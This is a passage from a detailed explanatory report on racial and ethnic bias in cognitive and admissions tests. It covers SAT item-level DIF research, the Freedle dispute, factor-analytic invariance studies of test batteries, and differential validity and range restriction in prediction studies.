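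If particular words cause DIF, changing them should reduce it. Curley and Schmitt (1993), in *Revising SAT-Verbal Items to Eliminate Differential Item Functioning*, tested this on 16 analogies and 7 sentence completions, most of them chosen because they had shown extreme DIF in trials. They rewrote all 23 and gave them to new candidates. The rewriting apparently reduced the extreme values, and DIF repeatedly came from the wording of the question or its correct answer rather than the reasoning it required. However, some improvement would be likely even without rewriting, because questions picked for extreme results in one sample usually look less extreme in the next, especially when the sample contains few minority candidates. Curley and Schmitt recommended larger samples.

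### The Freedle dispute

Roy Freedle, a psychologist who had worked at ETS, thought the small effects left in SAT questions formed a pattern. In *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003), he argued that Black candidates do worse than matched White candidates on easy verbal questions and slightly better on hard ones. He thought this happened because easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings vary between communities, while hard questions use rare words, which people mostly learn at school or from books. He later cited research by Clifford Hill and Eric Larsen in which Black eight-year-olds got a reading question wrong because "home", to them, could include a grandmother's or an aunt's house. Interviews showed they had understood the passage. But Freedle conceded that nobody had surveyed what each group means by common words, which makes his explanation hard to verify.

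He proposed giving minority candidates a second score, the Revised SAT, based only on the harder half of the verbal questions. By his calculations, this would raise some scores by 200 to 300 points and shrink the average gap between Black and White candidates by a third.

Neil Dorans of ETS objected that these calculations contained an error, which he explains again in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (2010). When calculating the success rate on a question, Freedle had excluded people who left it blank. Dorans imagines two equally able groups in which 80% get an early question right and 40% get a late one right. Everyone in one group attempts the late question, but only half of the other group does. Freedle's method would then give the second group a success rate of 80% on the late question, because 40 people in every 100 got it right and only 50 tried. Somebody interested only in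 vocabulary might still want to exclude blanks, but each percentage then describes a different set of people, so averaging them across questions, as Freedle did, has no clear meaning. With everyone included, the advantage of the hard half shrank substantially.

In *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, Dorans and Zeller (2004) also ran their own DIF analyses of the old tests Freedle had used, and their results were inconsistent with his. In a companion report, they found that a score from the hard half would be less reliable for Black candidates than one from the easy half (0.83 compared with 0.89). Dorans compares Freedle's proposal to a high-jump contest with the bar at eight feet. The gap between school athletes and everyone else disappears because nobody clears the bar, but the contest no longer shows how high each person can jump.

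Other critics attributed Freedle's pattern to guessing. *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* (Santelices and Wilson, 2015) summarises an argument by the statistician Howard Wainer, which assumes that White candidates are more able on average and that both groups are equally likely to guess correctly. By Kelley's formula, Black candidates would then have slightly lower average ability than White candidates with the same total score. This difference would show on easy questions, where success depends on ability, but not on questions so hard that most people guess. Because the matched groups have equal totals, Black candidates' lower scores on the easy questions must be offset by higher scores on the hard ones. The pattern could therefore arise without any biased questions.

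Freedle replied that low scorers guess less than his critics supposed. If people chose among five answers at random, each answer would attract about 20% of them, but real choices are much more uneven. On one analogy question, only 17% of White women with a score of 300 chose the correct answer, which by the usual convention would mean that all of them were guessing. Yet only 7% chose the least popular answer. Freedle assumed that guessers spread themselves evenly across the answers, so he used the least popular one to estimate how many there were. After allowing for blanks, he estimated that about half of these women had guessed. This is a fair criticism of the convention, but it doesn't refute Wainer's argument, which requires only that ability matter less on hard questions than on easy ones, as it probably does if half of the low scorers are guessing.

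In 2010, Santelices and Wilson repeated Freedle's analysis in *Unfair Treatment?*, using newer data and addressing some of the technical objections. They used SAT results from 1994 and 1999 for Californians whose best language was English. Each of their four samples included about 700 to 900 Black candidates. They found the same pattern for Black candidates on the verbal test, though it was weaker than Freedle had reported. Inside Higher Ed quoted their conclusion that the test "favors one ethnic group over another". A College Board spokeswoman told the same outlet that the California sample was too narrow and that the study presented inconsistent findings as fact.

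Dorans's reply identified a serious weakness in Santelices and Wilson's study, which described four editions of the test when there were only two, each given with its sections in two different orders. The study had correlated each question's DIF with the share of candidates who answered it correctly, so a negative correlation meant that Black candidates did relatively better on harder questions. The same 1999 questions gave a correlation of −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in the other. Dorans therefore analysed everyone who took the 1999 edition, including 28,753 Black and 227,931 White candidates.

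He stresses the resulting correlation of −0.18, but he measured difficulty by the success rate of Black candidates alone. This helps his case, because that success rate is also part of the DIF index, and anything that raises it pushes the correlation up towards zero. With difficulty measured across all candidates, as Santelices and Wilson had done, his data give −0.29, so the pattern was present in the 1999 edition. (In the 1994 edition the correlation was only −0.02, again using the success rate of Black candidates.) But the effect is small. With the spreads that Dorans reports, a correlation of −0.29 means that a question only 20% of candidates get right would favour Black candidates by about three percentage points relative to a question 90% get right.

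By 2015 Santelices and Wilson had tested the remedy by calculating revised scores for 2,234 Black candidates. They used the groups and test forms in which they had found the pattern, and followed Dorans and Zeller's advice on scoring. The average score rose from 383 to 407. If colleges used the higher of each candidate's two scores, the share of Black candidates scoring at least 600 would rise only from 3.5% to 3.8%.

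Some of the increase would occur even on a test with no DIF. The revised score is the total predicted for White candidates who did equally well on the hard half. Because a poor result on the hard half is partly bad luck, the prediction pulls low scores towards the White average. Consistent with this, the Black candidates who gained 100 points or more had averaged just 252 on the ordinary test.

Santelices and Wilson then followed candidates who enrolled at the University of California. For Black students, a model using the ordinary verbal score, school grades, the mathematics score and family background explained 9.8% of the variation in first-year college grades. With the higher of the two verbal scores instead, the model explained 9.3%. Overprediction of Black students' grades rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.114 grade points. The comparison of explained variation included only 78 Black students,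 all already admitted, so it could not have detected a modest benefit. Still, colleges have no reason, based on these results, to adopt the revised score. Santelices and Wilson concluded that researchers should look for the cause of the pattern and correct it when writing questions.

### How much of the gap flagged questions explain

On the 1999 edition, Black candidates answered an average of 49% of the 78 questions correctly and White candidates 62%, a gap of about ten questions.

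Dorans reports that the six editions given that year contained 468 verbal questions, of which 452 were in category A, 15 in B and one in C. The C question favoured Black candidates. Each edition had an average of two or three B questions. If all of them had disadvantaged Black candidates by 15 percentage points, about the maximum for a B question of medium difficulty, replacing them would have given the average Black candidate 0.4 more correct answers, closing 4% of the gap.

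Smaller effects in unflagged questions could add up to more. On the 1999 edition, the standardisation index ranged from −0.09 to +0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the values roughly followed a bell curve, the questions with negative values together lowered Black candidates' scores by about 0.9 of a correct answer. Correcting all of these questions, but none of those that favoured Black candidates, would close about 9% of the gap.

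### What matching on the total score hides

These estimates cannot show whether the whole test is too hard for one group, because DIF analysis compares each question with the rest of the test. For example, among candidates who answer exactly 50 of the 78 questions correctly, if the Black candidates do worse than the White candidates on some questions, they must do better on others by the same total amount. On the old SAT this balance was only approximate, because candidates lost a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer.

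The index can mislead when most questions share a flaw. Suppose ten questions on a 50-question test have a flaw that lowers Black candidates' chance of answering correctly by 10 percentage points, and the other forty are fair. The average reduction is 2 points per question, so the flawed questions show an index of about −0.08 and the fair ones about +0.02. The analyst would correctly suspect the flawed questions. If forty questions have the flaw, the average reduction is 8 points, so the flawed questions show about −0.02 and the ten fair ones about +0.08. The analyst would then wrongly suspect the fair questions of favouring Black candidates. If all fifty have the flaw, the index is zero for every question, even though Black candidates lose an average of five marks. Factor studies, which compare whole subtests, similarly struggle to detect a bias common to all the subtests.

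ETS tries to reduce this circularity by running the analysis twice. After the first run, it removes questions with high DIF from the total, then matches candidates on the remaining questions for the second. This helps when a few questions are flawed, but when most are, the procedure removes the fair ones. Zieky's main defence is that other evidence supports the total score as a measure of the relevant skill. That is reasonable, but if the evidence consists of prediction studies, it is not enough, because a test can predict equally well for two groups and still measure them unequally.

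Biases in single questions may also offset or reinforce one another across a test, according to the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning*. If one question unfairly favours White applicants and another unfairly favours Black applicants by the same amount, the bias has little effect on an employer who sees only the total. But the balance in the DIF statistics is no evidence that the real biases cancel, because matching test-takers on the total produces that balance automatically.

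Freedle cites a related argument by Jay Rosner, a critic of admissions tests, that test-makers choose new questions that produce similar patterns of results to the old ones, and so reject those on which Black candidates outperform White candidates. Some data from the ACT, the SAT's main rival, are consistent with this. Lin and Steedle, in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, examined thousands of trial questions from 2019 and 2020. Test-makers generally prefer questions that separate high from low scorers well, and in English, reading and science, the questions that did this best were more likely to favour White candidates. An innocent explanation is also possible, because if matched groups still differ slightly in ability, the questions most sensitive to ability will reveal the difference. DIF statistics alone can't show which explanation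 is right.

### How publishers screen questions

ETS has used DIF to screen SAT questions since the late 1980s. Under the rules Zieky describes, test developers choose category A questions first and use B questions when they run short. They may use a C question only if the test plan requires it, a second reviewer agrees, and somebody records why the difference is not unfair. When ETS can check questions only after a test, people who did not work on that test review every C question before scores go out, and ETS does not score any that may be unfair.

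In the ACT's trials, about 1,000 people answer each new question, and the analysis requires at least 200 in each group. To reach that number, ACT combines all minority candidates, of whom about 43% are Black, 37% Hispanic and 17% Asian. Combining them can hide DIF that affects one group. For example, a question that lowered Black candidates' chance of answering correctly by 10 percentage points and raised other minority candidates' chance by 7 or 8 would show almost no DIF.

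About 94% of ACT's trial questions were in category A. Reviewers looked for sources of bias in the rest and almost never found any. Some of the flagged mathematics questions contained only numbers and symbols. Lin and Steedle simulated tests with no biased questions, and the method still flagged up to 4% of the questions by chance. They conclude that ACT can reasonably keep a category B question when reviewers find nothing wrong with it. Many of these flags are probably false alarms, but the reviewers' failure to find a cause is weak evidence of fairness. A reviewer who has only ever used "home" in one sense would not notice the problem Hill and Larsen described.

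Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. Calderón et al. (2026), in *Differential item functioning analysis in large scale assessments*, study this problem using data from SABER 11, Colombia's school-leaving exam. The ETS categories partly guard against it by requiring a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance.

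For today's SAT, analysts have to match candidates on an estimate of ability that accounts for the difficulty of the questions, rather than on the number of correct answers. The test is adaptive, so a candidate's answers in the first part of a section determine how hard the second part is. Two people with 40 correct answers may have faced questions of quite different difficulty.

Many online hiring tests give applicants different questions, drawn from a large bank. A vendor's claim to have checked these questions for bias means little unless the vendor also reports how many people in each group answered each question, which groups it combined and how many questions fell into each category. An employer should also ask how many applicants in each group ran out of time.

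Language models can now write questions for such banks very cheaply, but finding enough people to try them out is still expensive. If a vendor wants 200 Black candidates to answer each of 1,000 new questions, and every candidate tries 20, it would need 10,000 Black candidates. If Black people make up 13% of those taking part, as they do among SAT takers, the vendor would need about 77,000 candidates altogether.

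A question bank written entirely by one model could also have a bias that DIF analysis would miss. If the model tended to use idioms more familiar to one group, every question might be affected, and matching candidates on their total score would hide the bias. The vendor could check for this by mixing the new questions into an established test and matching candidates on their scores on the older questions. This would show whether the new questions disadvantaged one group more than the old ones did, but it would not reveal any bias in the old test.

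## Factor studies: does the whole test measure the same abilities?

Psychometricians use multi-group factor analysis to check whether a whole subtest, such as vocabulary, is harder for one group than that group's verbal ability would suggest. Comparing questions one at a time cannot reveal this kind of bias. The analysis uses how strongly scores on several subtests correlate within each group and how far apart the groups' averages are on each subtest.

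### The model and its four steps

The model applies the straight-line equation introduced earlier to each subtest:

subtest score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from the correlations between subtest scores and call it a factor. If people who do well in reading also tend to do well in vocabulary and verbal reasoning, one verbal factor may account for all three. The subtest most closely correlated with the others has the highest loading on that factor. A large battery of tests needs several factors, such as verbal, spatial and memory.

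The analyst fits the model to both groups at once, then makes it stricter in four steps, checking each time whether it still describes the data about as well.

1. The same subtests must go with the same factors in each group. Suppose arithmetic word problems depend mainly on number skill in one group, but mainly on reading in another whose members are still learning English. The score then reflects different skills in the two groups, and comparing them makes little sense.
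2. The loadings must be equal. Suppose each extra unit of ability adds six points to the vocabulary score in group A but only four in group B, and people of average ability score the same in both. The subtest then understates the ability of strong candidates in B and overstates that of weak ones.
3. The intercepts must be equal. Otherwise, the gap in average scores no longer reflects the gap in ability.
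4. The error variances must be equal. Otherwise, as explained earlier, equally able people from the two groups can have different chances of reaching a pass mark.

Test manuals call these steps configural, metric, scalar and residual (or strict) invariance. If scores follow a bell curve, a test that passes all four meets the formal definition of measurement invariance given earlier.

### How a vocabulary subtest can mimic an ability gap

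Suppose a verbal test has three subtests, and an employer sees only the total score. The table compares two situations. In the first, the test is fair and group B's average ability is 0.4 units lower than group A's. In the second, the groups have the same average ability, but group B's vocabulary intercept is 8 points lower, perhaps because the word list suits group A's schooling better.

| Subtest | Loading | Gap if B's ability is 0.4 lower | Gap if only B's vocabulary intercept is lower |
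|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | 6 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Reasoning | 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 8 |

The employer sees an 8-point gap whether the groups differ in ability or the vocabulary subtest is biased. An analyst with the subtest scores can tell which is the case because, of the two, only a real difference in ability produces subtest gaps in proportion to the loadings.

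The first two steps would miss this bias. Taking 8 points from everyone in group B leaves the correlations within B unchanged, so the pattern and the loadings still match. Only the third step uses the group averages, which the bias changes.

Even then, the analyst has to assume that at least one subtest is fair. The scores in the last column would fit equally well if vocabulary were the fair subtest. Group B's ability would then be 1.33 units lower, and reading and reasoning would favour B by about 11 and 8 points. Most people would find one faulty subtest more believable than two, but the scores alone cannot confirm that judgement.

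Research on the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, shows how much the third step can matter. In 2004, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues concluded that the test was highly valid for the children of immigrants. They had found equal loadings, little DIF and only slight differences in prediction, but they had not compared intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan compared them for 196 seven-year-olds from the Dutch majority and 131 of Turkish or Moroccan descent, and found that three of the twelve subtests had lower intercepts for the minority children.

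The vocabulary subtest showed the most bias. The gap on it was 2.26 standard deviations, even though it had the lowest loading of the three subtests on its factor. Another of the three asked children to learn names, several of them from Dutch fairy tales. If the other nine subtests were fair, the bias lowered the minority children's IQ scores by about 7 points, enough to send some of them to special education by mistake. Many of these children did not speak Dutch as their first language, so the result is more relevant to tests taken in a second language than to the Black–White gap in the United States.

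Researchers often don't compare intercepts. Wicherts examined 110 factor studies of various groups and tests, all published in psychology journals in 2005, and found that only 27 had tested intercepts. In 69 of the 110, the researchers reported that their measure was invariant, but only 16 of those 69 had ruled out unequal intercepts.

### What studies of test batteries found

Some of the most useful evidence on verbal ability in American schoolchildren comes from the Woodcock-Johnson IV, a battery of tests that psychologists give to one person at a time. In *Examination of differential effects of cognitive abilities on reading and mathematics achievement*, Hajovsky and Chesnut (2022) used scores from the publisher's norming sample, the people whose results set the scale. It included 2,792 White, 504 African American and 165 Asian children and teenagers, and 644 who identified as Hispanic.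 The loadings and intercepts were equal across the racial and ethnic groups, so the battery passed the first three steps, but Hajovsky and Chesnut did not test the fourth.

The verbal factor in this analysis, "comprehension-knowledge", is measured by only two subtests, oral vocabulary and general information. People score higher on both if they have had more exposure to mainstream American words and facts. If a group had less of that exposure than its general verbal ability would suggest, it would score lower on both subtests, and the analysis would treat this as lower ability.

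Hajovsky and Chesnut also adjusted every subtest for whether the children's parents had more than a high-school education. This may have removed differences that would have appeared as unequal intercepts, and employers who use raw scores make no such adjustment. Each child took only part of the battery, and the publisher estimated the missing scores statistically. If the publisher did not account for race, the estimates would tend to blur any differences between the groups.

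Other children's batteries have mostly done well too. Trundt (2013), in *Construct Bias in the Differential Ability Scales, Second Edition (DAS-II)*, set out to test pattern, loadings and intercepts for Black, Hispanic and Asian children, comparing each group with two samples of White children in turn. Hajovsky and Chesnut cite a 2018 article by Trundt and colleagues, along with Caroline Scheiber's work on the Kaufman battery (KABC-II), as evidence that modern intelligence tests are generally invariant across racial groups. They note as an exception a 2021 study of the Wechsler scale for children by Scott Graves and colleagues, which used a sample from outside the publisher's norming programme and found two subtests that were not invariant by race. Neither was verbal, but the result is a reason to test more children whom psychologists see in ordinary practice.

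*Examination of the Factor Structure of a Global Cognitive Function Battery* (Barnes, Yumoto and colleagues, 2015) examined 18 tests that three long-running studies had given to older Black and White adults. The most constrained model, which treated the tests as working alike across race and over time, fitted acceptably. *Factor structure and measurement invariance of a neuropsychological test battery* (Gavett, Stypulkowski and colleagues, 2018) studied 736 Hispanic and non-Hispanic adults with an average age of 62. The battery, which included a language factor, passed all four steps, both between the ethnic groups and between people tested in English and in Spanish. These tests are designed to detect cognitive decline, so they may be easier for healthy people than a selection test would be.

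A test can also pass the first three steps and fail the fourth. *Measurement Invariance and Latent Mean Differences in the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales* compared people with and without a migration background on the German version of a short intelligence test. The intercepts were equal, but the error variances were not. Employers can still compare the groups' average scores fairly on such a test, but a pass mark may treat equally able people from the two groups differently.

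The newest edition of the Woodcock-Johnson has been tested less strictly than its predecessor. In *Measurement Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson V Assessments*, Wu, Oh and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 subtests taken by 2,953 White, 1,069 Hispanic and 706 African American people, plus 412 from other groups. They found the same factor pattern and equal loadings across groups, but ran no stricter tests because the battery was complex and those steps were beyond the scope of their paper. That is understandable for 57 subtests, but they could have tested intercepts on the verbal factor alone, which has eight subtests.

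Wu and colleagues nevertheless claim "strong support for the test's validity across diverse populations". Their results support only the narrower claim that the subtests relate to the underlying abilities in similar ways. They cannot show whether Black and White people with the same verbal ability get the same average scores, which is what matters when comparing the groups or applying one pass mark to both. Two of the four researchers work for the publisher, Riverside Insights, and the other two co-wrote the test. Academics ran the studies of the Woodcock-Johnson IV and the DAS-II, but they too relied on samples collected by the publishers.

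### The SAT's reading, writing and mathematics sections

Culpepper and colleagues applied the third step to a high-stakes test, the SAT, with far more data. They used College Board figures on students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008, when the test had separate sections for critical reading, writing and mathematics. They treated each college's intake in each year as a separate cohort, which gave 247 comparisons of Black and White students and 264 of Hispanic and White students.

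They assumed that one general ability underlies all three sections, that the reading section was fair, and that the loadings were equal. They then tested whether the intercepts for writing and mathematics differed between groups. Their method cannot test error variances.

The published figures for one cohort of 1,099 students, about 5% of them Black, show roughly how the comparison works. Based on the correlations among the sections, a difference in general ability that produces a 10-point gap in reading should produce gaps of about 8 points in mathematics and 9 in writing. For every 10 points of the Black–White gap in reading, the actual gap was about 16 points in mathematics and 10 in writing, so the writing gap was close to the prediction but the mathematics gap was about twice as large as predicted.

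Culpepper and colleagues found the same pattern across the colleges. At the 1% significance level, they rejected equal intercepts for mathematics in 74.5% of the Black–White comparisons and 29.9% of the Hispanic–White ones. On average, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower in mathematics than White students with the same general ability, and Hispanic students scored 0.19 lower. For writing, the average difference was only 0.02 for both groups, and none of the 511 comparisons was significant at the 1% level.

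The small average difference is better evidence about writing than the absence of significant results. Culpepper and colleagues had score data on all applicants but did not know how many applicants there were, so they used the smaller number of enrolled students, which made significant results harder to get. At the 5% level, chance alone would normally produce about 12 significant results in 247 comparisons, but they found only two.

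The two verbal sections therefore agreed closely with each other, but this doesn't show that they were fair, because the analysis assumed that the reading section was fair. Culpepper and colleagues chose reading as the reference point because the model then fitted more of the cohorts, and a better fit is not evidence that the reading questions were unbiased. If reading and writing had both understated Black students' ability by similar amounts, the estimated difference for writing would still have been close to zero.

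The result for mathematics also depends on the choice of reference point. Had mathematics been the reference point, the same data would have suggested that the verbal sections favoured Black students. Culpepper and colleagues also raise a simpler explanation, that Black students may have been further behind in mathematics than in reading, perhaps because of the courses their schools offered. Because two of the three sections are verbal, the "general ability" in the model is largely verbal, and a real extra gap in mathematical skill would show up as an unequal intercept. As with vocabulary, whether that counts as bias depends on what the college uses the score to measure.

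They then looked at first-year college grades and found that ordinary regression significantly overpredicted Black students' grades in 153 of the 247 Black–White comparisons. After they allowed for measurement error in the test scores, 41 of those 153 differences were no longer significant, which fits the earlier result that unreliable scores cause overprediction. But the average overprediction fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 grade points, so measurement error seems to account for little of it.

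Culpepper and colleagues also suggest that bias in the mathematics section may cause some of the overprediction. Ordinary regression overpredicted Black students' grades in 66% of the cohorts where the mathematics intercepts differed significantly, and in 34% of the others. This evidence is weak because large cohorts make both kinds of difference easier to detect, which could produce the link on its own. The direction is also odd, since in the earlier worked example, a test that understated a group's ability reduced overprediction of its performance.

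### Small samples, rules of thumb and shared bias

Many studies include too few minority candidates to detect a moderate bias. Culpepper and colleagues tested their method in simulations, using subtests with a reliability of 0.70. It detected an intercept difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation 71% of the time in samples of 1,000 people with 100 in the smaller group, but only 25% of the time in samples of 250 with 25 in the smaller group. A vendor's report of "no significant difference" from a sample of 250 is therefore weak evidence that a test is unbiased.

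In large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant, as they do in DIF analysis, so researchers rely on indices of how well the model fits. A common one, the comparative fit index (CFI), runs from 0 to 1, and analysts accept a stricter model if the CFI falls by less than a small amount. *An application of Bayesian measurement invariance to modelling cognition over time* (Williams, Chandola and Pendleton, 2018) reports that researchers disagree on this amount, with recommended limits between 0.002 and 0.01. In the paper's study, which followed older people in England over time, the CFI for memory tests fell by 0.004 at the intercept step, so the tests passed under some limits and failed under others.

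Wu and colleagues' software did not report the CFI for their statistical method, so they used another index and assumed that it would behave similarly. By their rules, the loadings were also equal across age groups, from six-year-olds to people over 80. Yet requiring equal loadings worsened the model's chi-square, a basic measure of misfit, about five times as much for age as for race. An index that covers 57 subtests may also barely change when one of them is badly biased.

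A model can also fit equally badly in every group, and Hajovsky and Chesnut concede that this may explain some published findings of invariance. For example, researchers disagree about whether the Woodcock-Johnson IV measures seven broad abilities or only four. Equal intercepts on a factor mean little if the factor is doubtful.

More data would not reveal a bias that affects every subtest in proportion to its loading. In the three-subtest example, suppose that the groups are equally able but something about the test lowers group B's scores by 3.2 points in reading and 2.4 in each of the others. A 0.4-unit difference in ability would produce exactly the same gaps, so the model fits perfectly, and the analyst reports an ability gap that does not exist. Tight time limits or unfamiliar instructions might have roughly this effect. So might stereotype threat, the worry about confirming a negative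 belief about one's group. Factor analysis would miss stereotype threat if it affected all the subtests in proportion to their loadings, but if it affected some much more than others, the intercepts would differ.

This problem is less serious when the subtests are varied. A single flaw is unlikely to lower scores on vocabulary, spatial puzzles and memory for digits in the right proportions to go undetected, so invariance across a broad battery is fairly good evidence against many kinds of bias. The evidence is weaker when all the subtests are verbal, because an unfamiliar style of English could affect all of them.

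Short hiring tests are the hardest to check. If a vendor keeps only each applicant's total score, there are no subtests to compare. A vendor that stores answers to each question could combine the questions into sections, or apply a version of the model to single questions, but it would still need enough applicants from each racial group. None of the batteries above is a hiring test, and results from children tested by a psychologist are weak evidence about applicants taking a timed twelve-minute test on a phone.

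### What equal measurement implies about causes

When the loadings and intercepts are equal across groups, the average gap on each subtest is its loading multiplied by the gap in ability. In 2003, Gitta Lubke, Conor Dolan and colleagues explained that, under this invariance, the groups' averages differ because of the same factors that partly explain why individuals within a group score differently. Invariance therefore rules out some explanations of a gap. If Turkish and Moroccan children did worse on the RAKIT only because they did not know Dutch fairy tales, the gap would be concentrated in a few subtests and the intercepts would differ.

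"The same factors" does not mean "the same causes". A factor such as verbal ability depends on many things, such as schooling, books at home, health and genes, and the model does not distinguish between them. In the three-subtest example, if group B's verbal ability were 0.4 units lower because all its members went to schools that taught less reading, the gaps would be 3.2, 2.4 and 2.4 points. Poverty, inheritance or any mixture of influences that lowered verbal ability by the same amount would produce the same gaps.

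Differences within groups can also have entirely different causes from differences between groups. In a famous example from the biologist Richard Lewontin, a gardener sows handfuls of the same mixed seed in two plots, one with good soil and one with poor soil. Conditions are uniform within each plot, so the plants there differ in height because of their genes, while the difference between the plots' average heights comes from the soil. A ruler measures height equally well in both plots, so invariance holds, but nobody could work out the effect of the soil from the ruler's accuracy. Similarly, even if genes contribute to differences in verbal ability within groups and a test is invariant, it doesn't follow that genes contribute to the gap between groups.

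Environmental explanations need separate evidence too. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the lower scores of older African Americans probably reflect differences in social and environmental experiences over their lives. This is plausible because many Black Americans of that generation attended segregated, underfunded schools. But the study's factor model tested only whether the battery measured the same abilities across groups, and it would have fitted just as well if the gap had another cause.

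Adjusting for family background does not show what causes a gap either. Hajovsky and Chesnut note that parents' education is linked to both genetic and environmental influences on children's abilities. If a gap shrinks after an adjustment for parents' education, that alone does not show which influence was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to change one influence while leaving the others alone, or find a case where that had happened, such as a school reform that reached some districts years before others.

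## Prediction studies: do equal scores mean equal performance later?

Prediction studies compare test scores with later performance, such as college grades or job ratings. They can show whether people from different racial groups with the same score go on to perform equally well, but, as explained earlier, they cannot settle whether a test measures verbal ability equally across those groups. Most workplace evidence comes from tests of general ability, in which verbal questions are only one part.

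### How researchers compare the groups

The researcher fits a regression line, performance = intercept + slope × score, in each group. If the slopes differ, an extra point on the test goes with a larger gain in performance in one group than in the other. If the slopes match but the intercepts differ, members of one group perform better on average at every score. Most researchers do this in a single equation, adding a term for group, which captures the difference in intercepts, and a term for group multiplied by score, which captures the difference in slopes.

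Differential prediction is a difference between the groups' regression lines, and differential validity is a difference between their correlations. A test can show either one without the other. Suppose test scores and job ratings have a correlation of 0.30 in both group A and group B, so there is no differential validity. If the standard deviation in each group is 10 for scores and 1 for ratings, both lines have a slope of 0.03 (0.30 × 1 / 10). Group A averages 50 on the test and 5.0 on the ratings. Group B averages 40 on the test, so A's line predicts an average rating of 4.7 for B. If B's ratings actually average 4.5, B's line is lower than A's, and A's line overpredicts B's performance by 0.2. If they average 4.9, B's line is higher and A's underpredicts by 0.2.

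Now suppose that one line fits both groups, with the same scatter around it, but B's test scores have a standard deviation of only 5. B's correlation is then about 0.16, against 0.30 in A, even though the line is equally accurate for both. The correlation shows how well the test distinguishes between members of the same group, so an employer comparing applicants from different groups needs to look at the lines instead.

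### Lower correlations for Black test-takers

In 2011, Berry, Clark and McClure pooled studies of cognitive ability tests in civilian jobs, college admissions and the armed forces. The average correlation between test scores and later performance was 0.33 for White and Asian test-takers, 0.30 for Hispanic test-takers and 0.24 for Black test-takers. *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings* (Roth, Le and colleagues, 2014) shows that the difference between the Black and White correlations depended heavily on the setting.

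| Setting | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Civilian jobs | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Armed forces | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The military studies, which mostly used training grades as the criterion, account for much of the overall difference. For an ordinary employer, the relevant figures are 0.19 and 0.16, which are both low and only slightly different.

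An earlier analysis found a wider difference in civilian jobs. In the late 1980s, a committee of the US National Research Council examined the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the government's employment service planned to use to refer job-seekers to employers. The committee's chapter *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* covers 72 studies with 6,290 Black and 11,923 White employees. The average correlation between test scores and performance measures, mostly supervisors' ratings, was 0.12 for Black employees and 0.19 for White employees. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, a Black employee in the top half of their group's scores has a 54% chance of being in the top half of its ratings, compared with 56% for a White employee.

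In a quarter of the 72 studies, the correlation for Black employees was 0.03 or less. The average study included only 87 Black employees, and small samples produce erratic correlations, so these results don't show that the test was useless in a quarter of the jobs. But sampling error cannot easily explain the lower average correlation for Black employees, which the committee said raised serious questions about the test's validity for Black applicants.

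### Range restriction

Researchers can usually compare scores with performance only for people who got the job or the college place. This excludes many low scorers and narrows the spread of scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. This effect, called range restriction, could be stronger for Black applicants even if the test predicts equally well for everyone.

Roth and colleagues cite an example from a 1979 paper by John Hunter and others. Test scores correlate 0.50 with performance among all applicants of either race, the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, and the employer hires everybody above a mark that 40% of White applicants reach. About 11% of Black applicants reach it. The standard deviation of scores among White hires is 56% of what it was among White applicants. Among Black hires, who all come from the upper end of their group's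 distribution, it is 41%. If r is the correlation among applicants and u is the fraction of the standard deviation that remains, then

correlation among those hired = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This gives 0.31 for White employees and 0.23 for Black employees, so a researcher who studied only the people hired would find differential validity that did not exist among the applicants.

Roth and colleagues simulated this process for a range of jobs, using the score gap from Roth's 2001 meta-analysis. For a simple job with a true correlation of 0.30 in both groups, hiring only the top half of applicants lowered the correlation to 0.19 in one group and 0.15 in the other. Across the scenarios, most differences between the groups were about 0.04 or 0.05, close to those in the table for jobs and colleges. The simulations could not reproduce the military difference of 0.17.

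The usual statistical correction can also give inaccurate results. When Roth and colleagues applied the same correction to both groups, a true correlation of 0.30 came out as 0.32 for White employees and 0.25 for Black employees. Correcting each group separately recovered 0.30 for both.

These simulations show that range restriction could produce the observed differences if employers hire strictly in order of test scores. Many employers also consider interviews and experience, and in many validation studies researchers test people already in the job. Range restriction then depends on how closely the earlier selection followed the abilities the test measures.

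Roth and colleagues' data from real applicants support their argument less than they first appear to. In one set, about 118,000 Black and White applicants for professional jobs took a federal agency's verbal test. Accepting the top 40% would have left nearly equal standard deviations among those accepted, at 1.9 for Black and 2.1 for White applicants. The standard deviation would have shrunk to 15% of its original size among Black applicants and 26% among White applicants, but Black applicants' scores were much more spread out before selection (12.9 compared with 7.9). If the same regression line, with the same scatter around it, described both groups, the correlations between scores and job performance among those accepted would also be nearly equal.

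Berry, Cullen and Meyer (2014), in *Racial/Ethnic Subgroup Differences in Cognitive Ability Test Range Restriction*, estimated how much restriction had occurred in each racial group, using hundreds of studies with more than a million people. It was about the same across groups in civilian jobs and college admissions. In the armed forces, Black test-takers' scores were more restricted than White test-takers', but the difference was too small to explain the gap in correlations. After correction for restriction, correlations for Black and Hispanic test-takers were still 11% to 18% lower than for White test-takers.

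A study of more than 140,000 SAT-takers, *The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity* (2013), corrected for range restriction separately in each group. It also used grades in individual courses, because choosing easier courses can raise a student's average. These corrections increased the differences in correlation between groups. Measured restriction is better evidence than simulated restriction, so differential validity is probably real, though it is modest outside the armed forces and nobody has established its cause.

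### Overprediction at work

The National Research Council's committee also compared the regression lines in its 72 studies. The slopes differed significantly at the 5% level in only two, fewer than expected by chance. But most of the studies were too small to detect a moderate difference, so the committee also counted which group had the steeper slope in each study. The slope was steeper for White employees in 47 studies and for Black employees in 25, which suggests a small real difference.

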